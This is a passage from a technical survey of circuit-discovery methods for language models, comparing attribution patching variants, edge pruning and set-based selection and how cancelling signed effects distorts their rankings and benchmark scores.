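Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that this estimate can miss important components when their direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Suppose a component's direct effect is +10 and its indirect effect is −9, for a total of +1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. An 11% error would make it 0.01. The component then drops far down the ranking, although the estimate of each part was fairly good. This is the condition-number problem again, with approximation error in place of rounding error.

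Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's *L* layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer. This removes every path through that layer and so breaks up the cancellation. GradDrop then combines the absolute values of the estimates:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\, \sum_{s \,:\, \ell \notin s} \hat{I}_s(n) \right|$$

where $\hat{I}_s$ is the estimated effect along the path through the set of layers *s*.

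Suppose the component above is in the first layer of a 12-layer model and its whole indirect effect runs through layer 8. Blocking layer 8 leaves the direct effect of 10. Blocking the component's own layer leaves 0, and blocking any one of the other ten layers leaves 0.1. The twelve results sum to 11, and dividing by 11 gives 1. This matches the true effect exactly only by luck, since the result would be 0.53 with 24 layers. But the component is no longer near the bottom of the ranking.

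Kramár and colleagues tested this on neurons in Pythia-12B, with a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in. To check that cancellation explained the misses, they divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect, ignoring signs. For the three most important neurons that GradDrop recovered, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect. In the first two, indirect effects must have cancelled at least 81% and 92% of the direct effect. The third neuron has no direct effect to cancel, so it doesn't fit this explanation. Two of its indirect routes may have opposed each other, which GradDrop could also correct, but the ratio can't show that.

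The problem depends on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when results are averaged over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend it mainly for single pairs of prompts.

They use the estimates only to decide which components to ablate first. The ablations reveal any component that ranked too high, but not one that ranked too low to be tested. To limit that risk, they ablate random subsets of the untested components and calculate an upper bound on the largest effect they could have missed. The bound assumes that effects roughly add up. If pairs of components interact, the estimate for each component is biased by its total interaction with the others, multiplied by the probability of including a component in a subset (1% or 3% in their experiments).

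Checking by ablation also means judging neurons by their net effect again. A neuron with paths of exactly +10 and −10 would get a high GradDrop score, but ablating it would change nothing, so the check would discard it. That is correct if the aim is to find neurons whose removal matters, but it would be a mistake if the aim is to describe which paths are active.

### Scores added up before ranking

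Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to edges, multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Most automated methods then add up each edge's scores over all token positions before ranking the edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this summing misleads.

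| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −6 | −3 | +1 |
| B | +4 | +4 | +4 | +12 |
| C | +10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |

Edge A ties for the highest score at any single position but ranks last because its scores cancel when added. Edge C has no cancellation but still ranks below B, which has a smaller effect at more positions. Taking absolute values before adding would raise A's total to 19 and put it first, but C would still rank below B.

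To measure the first problem, Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's edges on the IOI task twice, once taking absolute values before adding over positions and once after. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they applied one method to different samples of prompts. The second problem was about as common, at 17.5%.

Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each position and includes the attention edges that connect positions. When prompts differ in length, a language model divides them into labelled spans, such as the subject of the sentence, so that PEAP can combine scores for the same span across prompts.

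Haklay and colleagues judged circuits by how often they gave the same next token as the full model. On a task about years, the new circuits in GPT-2 small matched the old ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. The new circuits were also much smaller at similar accuracy on IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a gender-bias task in Llama-3-8B.

Not all of this gain comes from avoiding cancellation. A circuit that ignores position must include an edge at every position or leave it out entirely, while the new circuits can include it at only some positions, so they can need fewer edges even when no scores cancel. Scores can also still cancel, because the method adds signed scores within a span and averages them over prompts.

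Adding scores over positions is still common. Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026) did this when searching for copying circuits, then checked how much position mattered. The cosine similarity between edge scores for words of different frequencies was almost the same whether they kept positions separate (0.949 to 0.982) or added over them first (0.948 to 0.987). They warn that signed scores can cancel, so one can't tell from these figures how much of the remaining difference is due to position.

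A component's scores can also cancel across prompts. Kramár and colleagues measured this for each component as 1 − 1/*R*, where the cancellation ratio *R* is the sum of the absolute effects divided by the absolute value of their sum. They found frequent cancellation on the IOI task, so they average the absolute values of the estimates. They didn't measure how many components would be missed without this change. A component that raises the correct logit on half of the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half can now rank high, even though its average effect is zero. This helps if we want to know which components are active, but not if we only care about the average effect.

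### Gradients that have gone flat

A gradient measures the effect of a small change, but replacing an activation with its value on another prompt can change it a lot. Suppose an attention weight is a sigmoid of a score (as it is when only one key changes) and the score is 6. The weight is then 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If the counterfactual prompt lowers the score to −6, the weight falls by 0.995, but the gradient estimate of the fall is 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03. That is more than 30 times too small, even without any cancellation.

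Kramár and colleagues avoid this by recalculating the attention weights exactly for each altered query or key and using gradients only for the rest of the model. Together, the recalculations take less compute than two forward passes. For attention components on the Barcelona prompt, this correction helped more than GradDrop did.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, instead average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, mixes the input embeddings of the counterfactual and the original in *m* steps, usually five, and scores the edge from *u* to *v* as

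$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v\, \mathcal{L}\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

where *z* and *z′* are the embeddings of the two prompts, and $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of *u* on them. In the sigmoid example, if the score changes in a straight line, the average slope at the five points is 0.082. This predicts a fall of 0.984, very close to the true 0.995.

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges by their count. The difference between methods was greatest for subject-verb agreement, where circuits found by edge attribution patching (EAP) did nothing useful with fewer than 1,000 edges. EAP scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low, although the task needs that edge. It also selected many heads without selecting any edge leading into them. Hanna and colleagues delete such heads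 because they receive only counterfactual input, and this left the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty.

EAP-IG reproduced the ranking from real ablations better than EAP did among roughly the top 50 edges but, surprisingly, not overall. A method can therefore rank thousands of edges reasonably well and still produce a useless circuit because it misses one edge near the top.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *EAP-GP* that some of the points EAP-IG uses contribute little to its estimate. On an edge they examined for the IOI task, the gradient was close to zero along the first and last fifths of the straight line. They replaced the line with a route that depends on the model, moving the activation at each step in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the counterfactual.

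The table shows the share of GPT-2 small's performance recovered with 2.5% of the edges (about 812).

| Method | IOI | Years task | Time for IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 13 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 50 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 233 s |

The improvement is large on IOI and small on the years task, where plain EAP already did well. EAP-IG and EAP-GP lack additive completeness because both multiply an average gradient by the total change in an activation, although the activation doesn't generally change at a constant rate along the route. Their scores are useful for ranking edges, but we can't read them as shares of the logit difference. Complete Path Contribution avoids this problem by including the rate of change at every point.

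### Searches that leave out negative components

Andersen and colleagues warn that automated searches such as ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and removes those with little effect, may omit components that lower the model's performance. This can happen, for example, if a search keeps an edge only when ablating it lowers the logit difference by a set amount, because it then discards every edge whose ablation raises the logit difference. On IOI, those would include the edges through which the negative name movers act.

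Selecting the highest signed scores has the same result. Hanna and colleagues note that this produces circuits that perform better but leave out important components that lower performance. They therefore select by absolute score, as do Zhang and colleagues. Andersen and colleagues also accept heads with unusually large effects in either direction. In Oskin's comparison of rankings, however, absolute values were worse for finding components that support the answer.

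Another remedy is to measure effects with KL divergence, which rises whichever way an ablation moves the output. Plain EAP can't use this measure because it takes its gradient on the original prompt with nothing altered, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero and so the gradient is also zero. EAP-IG can use it because the mixed inputs change the output.

A high score doesn't show that a circuit includes the negative components. On a task where the model names the category a word belongs to, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a circuit of 2,000 edges that recovered the model's full performance, while circuits based on real ablations did not. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the better-scoring circuit may have left out important heads that lower performance on this task.

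### How attribution graphs are pruned

The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues start with signed edges. An edge's value is the source feature's activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to the target. But signs play no part in deciding which edges and nodes to keep. The pruning works as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target, so that each target's incoming shares add up to 1.
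2. Multiply the shares along every route from a node to the output, and add up the products. If *A* is the matrix of shares, this sum is $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$. Weighting the result by the probabilities of the output tokens gives the node's influence.
3. Keep the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of all influence.
4. Score each remaining edge by its share multiplied by its target's influence, and keep the top edges until they account for about 98% of the total.

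Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand as a compromise between keeping important paths and making the graph small enough to read. Their pseudocode returns unsigned shares even for the edges it keeps, so anyone who implements it must recover the signs from the original graph.

Ignoring signs has the advantage of keeping features whose effects cancel. Suppose a feature raises the logit by 5 through one route and lowers it by 5 through another. Its signed total would be zero, and it would disappear from the graph. Its unsigned influence isn't zero, but it would be the same if both routes raised the logit by 5.

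The cut-off is less safe. Suppose the five paths in our running example are five features that connect directly to the output. Their shares of the influence, with signed contributions in parentheses, are 32% (+6), 26% (−5), 21% (+4), 16% (−3) and 5% (+1). The first three make up 79%, so the rule keeps only those. Their contributions add up to 5, which is 167% of the true logit difference of 3. Ameisen and colleagues report a 20% loss from pruning, but they measure unsigned influence, so this figure doesn't limit the error in the logit to 20%.

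Pruning can also remove a small input that determines whether a feature is active. If a feature receives inputs of +10, −9.5 and +0.5, its total input is 1. The +0.5 edge has only 2.5% of the influence, but removing it would halve the total, which could be enough to switch the feature off.

Each edge is a signed sum over linear paths, so some cancellation is hidden before pruning starts. If two paths contribute +8 and −8, the edge is zero, and taking its absolute value afterwards doesn't recover them. Haklay and colleagues found the same mistake with token positions, where scores were summed before taking absolute values.

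Ameisen and colleagues tested their influence score by ablating every feature on 20 prompts and measuring the KL divergence. Influence predicted the effect of an ablation better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output. This is good evidence for the score as a guide to single features, but it doesn't test whether the features above the cut-off add up to the right output. *DifFRACT* still uses the same unsigned shares to prune its graphs of an image-generating model, after combining token positions.

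### Is it the score or the cut-off?

Replacing estimated scores with exact ones, while keeping the selection rule the same, shows how much of a circuit's shortfall comes from the estimates. Hanna and colleagues effectively did this by including circuits based on real ablations in their comparison. On IOI, circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from exact effects on the logit difference soon passed 80%, so the estimated scores caused much of the shortfall. On the category task, circuits from exact scores beat EAP's but recovered less than the one from EAP-IG with KL divergence, so exact scores don't guarantee the best-performing circuit.

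The opposite test keeps the scores and changes the selection rule. Hanna and colleagues did this and got more faithful circuits from a greedy search than from taking the edges with the largest absolute scores. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping 2.8% of the edges instead of 2.5% sometimes made the circuit worse on IOI. They suggest that ranking by absolute score had let in edges that harm performance.

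The form of the cut-off also matters. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which traces language models' mistakes on realistic benchmarks, offers two rules for pruning its graphs. The first keeps every edge whose absolute value exceeds a fixed threshold, which puts no limit on what the omitted edges add up to. The second keeps the largest edges between each pair of layers until they hold a chosen share of the total absolute value. This does limit what is omitted from a single sum, but the limit grows relative to the net as the cancellation ratio rises, so a cut-off of 98% means little unless we also know that ratio.

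Ranking can fail even with a good score and a sensible cut-off, because importance is spread over too many weights. Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness, which comes close to a weight's true importance, for a random sample of 7,765 weights. They estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the 331 million such weights in the model (about 8 million), and keeping 99% would take 13.6% (about 45 million). They doubt that a better score would shorten the list much, and think it more promising to look for different units in which fewer weights matter.

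## Does selecting paths as a set work better than ranking them singly?

Selecting paths as a set can work better than ranking them singly, but so far the gains have been smaller than the argument for it would lead one to expect. Choosing paths together lets a method account for interactions that individual scores miss, but it also makes it easier to find a set that adds up to the right total without reflecting how the model produces it.

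### Why the best set may leave out the best single term

In the five-path example (+6, +4, −5, −3 and +1, which sum to 3), the single path closest to the sum is +4. The closest pair is +6 and −3, which matches the sum exactly but doesn't include +4. So no single ranking of these paths gives the best set at every size, even though their contributions simply add.

Interactions between paths can also make a ranking of single paths select the wrong set. Suppose a logit difference of 1.7 comes from an OR gate, which supplies 1 if either of its two inputs is active, and from two independent paths that add 0.4 and 0.3. Removing either OR input alone changes nothing, so ranking by removal puts the independent paths first. Removing those two lowers the output by 0.7, but removing both OR inputs would lower it by 1. Ranking by restoration has the opposite problem. Each OR input restores 1 by itself,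 so the two tie for first place, but keeping both restores no more than keeping one. Keeping one OR input and the 0.4 path would restore 1.4. More accurate measurements wouldn't fix either ranking, because each path's individual score is already correct.

Searching over sets has its own risk, because thousands of terms form so many subsets that some will match almost any target by luck, as +6 and −3 do here. A search that optimises the match may well find these subsets.

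### Choosing better from existing scores

The smallest change keeps the single scores and only changes how edges are chosen from them. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, started from EAP-IG scores and tried three changes to the selection:

- **A sign filter.** They recomputed the scores on ten resamples of the prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges with non-negligible scores changed sign between samples. The filter keeps an edge only if the interval $\mu \pm 1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{10}$ lies entirely on one side of a threshold, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of its ten scores.
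- **A quota for positive edges.** They fill a set share of the circuit with the highest positive scores, and the rest by absolute value.
- **Integer programming.** Greedy search builds a circuit backwards from the output, one edge at a time. They replaced it with a solver that finds the connected set of at most *k* edges with the highest total score.

The sign filter is less strict than it appears because it divides the spread between resamples by √10. That spread already measures how uncertain a score is, so the resulting interval is too narrow. With a threshold of zero, an edge could change sign in about a quarter of the resamples and still pass.

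For CMD (distance from the model's behaviour, lower is better), they used the solver with the quota, and for CPR (performance recovered, higher is better), they used it with the sign filter. The table shows the test results. MCQA is a multiple-choice task, and ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Task and model | CMD, greedy | CMD, new | CPR, greedy | CPR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.031 | 0.029 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
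| IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.037 | 0.037 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 0.066 | 0.076 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| MCQA, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.185 | 0.182 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.088 | 0.091 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| ARC (easy), Gemma-2-2B | 0.046 | 0.045 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

Each combination beat greedy search in four of six cases, mostly by a few per cent. The sign filter was risky for CMD. On IOI validation data, it improved CMD from 0.056 to 0.035 in Gemma but worsened it from 0.025 to 0.285 in Qwen.

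In early experiments, the solver found sets with much higher total scores than greedy search did, but those sets weren't much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the scores are too far from the edges' real importance. Another problem is that the objective adds up individual scores and ignores interactions between edges, so the solver can't detect that two OR inputs are redundant. With signed scores and a budget of two, it would choose +6 and +4 in the five-path example and recover 333% of the net. A higher total score is therefore weak evidence that the circuit describes the model. The solver also scales poorly with the number of edges, and the quota needs tuning for each model and task.

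### Learning a mask for every edge at once

Edge Pruning drops single scores altogether. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give every edge a mask *z* between 0 and 1 and train all the masks together by gradient descent. The input to component *i* becomes

$$\sum_j \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde y_j \big)$$

where $y_j$ is the output of an earlier component *j* in the masked run and $\tilde y_j$ its output on the counterfactual prompt. Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model while pushing the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, a threshold turns each mask into 0 or 1. Each edge's gradient depends on the current masks of all the others, so the method can respond to redundancy. KL divergence also penalises overshoot, which a total of signed scores does not.

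On an IOI dataset with many sentence templates, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method in GPT-2 small with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also recovered the known circuits of two transformers compiled from programs. In CodeLlama-13B, the circuits it found matched the full model's performance on true/false expressions with under 0.04% of the model's 3.88 million edges. That run needed 32 H100 GPUs, partly because the method stores every component's output separately. Bhaskar and colleagues accept that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent how the full model computes its answer.

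A separate training run for each circuit size is expensive. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead learn one score $s_i$ per component that serves all sizes. At each step they draw a size *k* at random and set the masks to

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

where *σ* is the sigmoid function and the constant $c_k$ makes the masks add up to *k*. They then adjust the scores to improve the masked model's output. After a single step, the expected scores are equivalent to a version of Integrated Gradients, which scores terms singly. Only further training lets one component's score depend on the others'.

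The result is an ordering, so each set contains all the smaller ones, but the best sets of different sizes don't always nest this way. This may matter little in practice, because two older methods that train a separate mask for each size also found nearly nested sets, using about 50 times as much compute.

Matryoshka Attribution leads the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But a circuit that reproduced the model exactly would score about 1. In these tests the training maximised the logit difference, so it favoured circuits that leave out whatever opposes the answer. Arora and colleagues note that CPR has no upper limit and depends mostly on large circuits, and they added a measure based on accuracy that gives small circuits more weight. On that measure, Matryoshka Attribution was ahead of Integrated Gradients for some kinds of component and slightly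 behind for others. Neither measure penalises a circuit for overshooting the full model, so a better score is evidence that the circuit can do the task, not that it works as the intact model does.

### Removing sets while holding backups still

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a method, JuntaLearner, to find sets of heads whose joint ablation does the most damage. JuntaLearner can also hold some later heads fixed so that they can't compensate for the removed ones. Unlike conditional co-ablation, it doesn't need a known group of main heads to remove first.

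Let *a* be the original prompt, *a′* the counterfactual, *M* the heads to ablate and *W* the later heads to hold fixed, which the paper calls witnesses. The effect of a set is

$$\Delta(M; W) = Y(a) - Y\big(a,\, M(a'),\, W(a)\big)$$

where *Y* is the logit difference. The heads in *M* take their values from the counterfactual prompt, those in *W* keep their values from the original prompt, and everything else recomputes. Nobody knows in advance which heads to fix, so the objective averages over random choices:

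$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(M, W) \sim p_{\theta,k}} \big[ \Delta(M; W) \big]$$

Here *k* is the number of heads in *M*, and *θ* contains one number per head that controls how often the head is drawn. Training works as follows:

1. Start with every head's number at zero.
2. Add random noise to the numbers and take the *k* highest heads as *M*. Draw several such sets.
3. For each set, choose a fixed share of the later heads at random as *W*.
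4. Run the model on the same prompt pairs for every set and measure how far the logit difference falls.
5. Use an approximate gradient to raise the numbers of heads that make the fall larger.
6. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets. The default sizes for GPT-2 small are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.

The large sets reveal effects that depend on several heads at once, and the small ones help distinguish between the heads in a good set. A single final ranking produces circuits of every size. It uses the gradients recorded during training instead of the final values, because the optimiser rescales each head's updates, which hides the size of its effect.

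On the IOI task, ordinary scoring ranked the backup name movers above the main name movers, 0.74 to 0.14. Averaging over sets of fixed heads reversed the order, with the main name movers ahead 1.16 to 0.60.

The second order is correct only if the later heads respond solely to damage. The evidence on backups suggests that at least some of them already respond to the main name movers in the intact model. If so, holding them fixed overstates the main name movers' net effect.

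Fixing heads can also hide real causes. If all later heads are fixed, an ablated head can affect the output only directly or through MLPs. S-inhibition heads, which work by changing where the name movers attend, would then seem to have almost no effect.

### Kill, net and CRS

Vaidyanathan and colleagues score circuits on faithfulness, on necessity (which they call kill) and on a new measure called net, all without holding any heads fixed. Net takes kill and subtracts the average damage that the same ablation does to a set *T* of other tasks:

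$$\text{net} = \min(1, \text{kill}) - \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} \max(0, \text{kill}_j)$$

The net score helps detect circuits that do damage by breaking something the model needs everywhere, but it also penalises a circuit for including heads that several tasks share. For example, the IOI circuit uses induction heads, and induction is one of the other tasks. A circuit could raise its net score by leaving out shared heads, even though a description of the model should include them.

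The circuit recognition score (CRS) summarises each of these over circuit sizes. It caps values at 1 and averages them on a logarithmic scale of circuit size, so the step from one head to two counts as much as the step from ten to twenty. This fixes CPR's bias towards large circuits, but the cap hides overshoot. In the five-path example, adding the most positive paths first gets a CRS of 1, even though it recovers 200% to 367% of the net effect at the first three sizes. Adding paths in order of absolute value gets about 0.78.

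### How much did the sets add?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested attention heads in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction, and tracking which object is in which box. The table shows the average CRS over the fifteen combinations of model and task.

| Ranking | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best setting for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
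| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Single-head ablation, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Single-head ablation, absolute | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner did barely better than ablating heads one at a time and ranking them by signed effect. Keeping the sign mattered far more than training on sets. Switching from absolute to signed effects raised kill by 0.08, and switching from signed effects to JuntaLearner raised it by another 0.01. The top row looks better partly because it shows the best of 24 to 76 configurations in each case.

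The default setting for each model holds no heads fixed, so the results in the second row don't come from fixing heads. Fixing all later heads lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it raised the net score but lowered the kill and faithfulness scores.

The better evidence for sets comes from comparing training on shrinking sets with training on single heads throughout. Shrinking sets did better on all three scores in all three models. But these results are estimates from a statistical model fitted to the training runs, and each of the nine differences was smaller than one standard deviation of its uncertainty, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

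Speed is a clearer advantage in large models. Ablating heads singly takes one run per head for every prompt pair, while the number of runs JuntaLearner needs doesn't depend on the number of heads. On Llama's slowest task, JuntaLearner trained in 14 to 16 minutes, while exact single-head ablation took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact ablation.

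Each learned method did better on the test that matched its training. Matryoshka Attribution trains by ablating everything outside the circuit, as the faithfulness test does, and it beat JuntaLearner's default on faithfulness in eight of fifteen cases. JuntaLearner trains by ablating the circuit itself, as the kill test does, and its default did better on kill in twelve cases and on net in thirteen.

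The MIB test showed the same split. Across twelve combinations of model and task, one untuned JuntaLearner run had better average kill and net scores than Matryoshka Attribution's published circuits. The published circuits scored better on CPR, mostly because they overshot, and on CRS for faithfulness, because they recovered the behaviour slightly earlier. On CMD, where lower is better, the reported totals give averages of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution. Randomly ranked edges scored 0.75 on IOI in GPT-2 small. Matryoshka Attribution therefore leads the leaderboard for recovered performance but matches the model very poorly.

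JuntaLearner's good CMD is some evidence that its circuits reproduce the model's average output. A high kill score shows that the model depends on a set of heads. It doesn't show what the heads compute or whether each one is needed.

### Learning how to prune

All of these methods start afresh for each task. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a single policy that prunes GPT-2 small for many tasks. At each step the policy removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes every remaining edge out of one component, or stops. Its reward is the change in

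$$w\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) - \lambda \max(0,\ \tau - f)$$

where *k* of the *K* candidate edges remain, *f* is faithfulness measured with KL divergence, *τ* is a target for *f*, and *w* and *λ* are weights. Because *λ* is large, the policy learns to remove as much as it can without falling below the target.

The policy can't search the whole model, so EAP-IG first cuts about 32,000 edges to 3,000. Within that pool, the policy's circuits were at least as faithful as the same number of top-scored edges on nine of ten tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the policy's edges scored too low to be among those top edges. Deleting them reduced faithfulness on nine tasks, which is direct evidence that choosing edges as a set can work better than taking the top-scored ones.

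The policy didn't beat a good search run separately for each task, though. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of ten tasks. For IOI, it needed 211 edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.90, while the policy's circuit had 1,123 edges and reached 0.96. ACDC tests each edge with its earlier removals in place, so it doesn't rank edges by independent scores either. For IOI, ACDC used 11,918 model runs and the policy used 2,528, not counting about 600,000 to train the policy.

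Khadka also found that the circuits contained most or all of the components that earlier studies had named. This is weak evidence that the circuits describe the model, because a circuit with hundreds of edges can include a large share of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs.

### Scoring whole paths

The methods so far choose components or edges. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (short for Isolating Path Effects), measure one complete path at a time. Take a path from *a* through *b* and *c* to the output, with inputs $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_c$. To remove it, they remove *a*'s output from *b*'s input, compute how *b*'s output changes, and pass on only that change:

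$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_a &= -f_a(x_a) \\
\Delta_b &= f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b) \\
\Delta_c &= f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c)
\end{aligned}$$

The method adds $\Delta_c$ to the final residual stream and measures how the prediction changes. In the counterfactual version, $\Delta_a$ is *a*'s output on the other prompt minus its original output. Only the components on the path need to run again.

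This isolates the path, but it doesn't make path effects additive. Removing either input path of an AND gate still removes the gate's whole output, so adding the two effects counts the same loss twice.

IPE searches backwards from the logits and extends a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends, which can be false when paths cancel. If two complete paths contribute +8 and −8 and share their last steps, the shared part has an effect near zero and the search drops both. The search by Liu and colleagues avoids this by calculating an upper limit for every partial path. IPE also keeps only paths with effects above a positive threshold, so in the five-path example it would find +6, +4 and +1 and miss both opposing paths.

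On IOI in GPT-2 small, IPE found 97.5% of the components in the published circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. With counterfactuals, its CPR of 2.24 and CMD of 0.02 were close to those from ablating every edge. It did much worse on Qwen2.5, where its CMD on IOI was 0.57, compared with 0.72 for a random ranking and 0.01 for a version of EAP-IG. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search covered too few paths. Lowering the threshold would help, but the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

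MIB accepts only scores for edges, so the researchers gave each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths through it. Two different lists of paths can produce the same edge scores, so even the good results on MIB aren't evidence about paths.

### Can a linear factorisation keep paths apart?

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, make a stronger claim. (Hang Chen, the first author, also led the work on AND, OR and ADDER gates.) They split each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 terms that add up exactly to its output, and state that removing a path therefore doesn't affect components outside it. For an MLP that reads the stream *X* and the attention output, the split is

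$$\text{mlp}(\text{attn}(X) + X) = \text{mlp}(\text{attn}(X)) + \text{mlp}(X) + \text{Cps}(X)$$

The last term, called compensation, is defined as whatever remains after the first two, so the equation is exact for any function.

The MLP that broke the residual expansion, ReLU(*z* − 1), shows why an exact factorisation isn't enough. When the stream and the attention output are both 1, the compensation term supplies the missing 1. If we remove the attention output, the real MLP receives 1 and outputs 0. Keeping the compensation at 1 makes the factorisation output 1, which is wrong. Recomputing it gives the correct 0, but then removing a path has changed a term outside that path. The claim that the paths are independent therefore holds only if the compensation stays fixed, which gives the wrong output.

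The earlier version of the paper, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), derives these terms in more detail. It acknowledges that the compensation term depends on the input and would vanish only if no more than one term entered the MLP. The method never prunes the compensation term, so all the interactions inside the MLP stay in a term that belongs to no path.

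Paths from different earlier layers also still interact inside the term mlp(*X*), because *X* already contains everything those layers wrote.

The method prunes the model for many prompts and for two altered versions of each, one meant to remove the skill under study and one containing only the last token. A path's score is the share of prompts where pruning keeps it for the original but for neither altered version. This selects paths that often accompany a skill. The method doesn't use the split to measure how much each path adds, and it can't show whether the paths support or oppose the answer, or whether their contributions cancel. It is also slow. The search in the earlier version tests up to about 41,000 connections for each prompt in GPT-2 small.

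To test the selected paths, Chen and colleagues removed them and counted how often the pruned model still gave the original token. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 0% and 8%. Removing 500 random paths, roughly as many as a skill has, left accuracy at 18% to 30%, and removing just 50 left it at 46% to 62%. The selected paths matter more than random ones, but removing almost any large group severely reduces accuracy.

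Removing the paths for one skill also destroyed all the other skills. The researchers argue that complex skills contain simpler ones, so they would expect some of this loss, but general damage to the model would look the same. The two versions of the paper report identical figures for this test but describe different pruning procedures, so it isn't clear which procedure produced the figures. These results have no accompanying faithfulness score because the selected paths can't reproduce the model's output by themselves.
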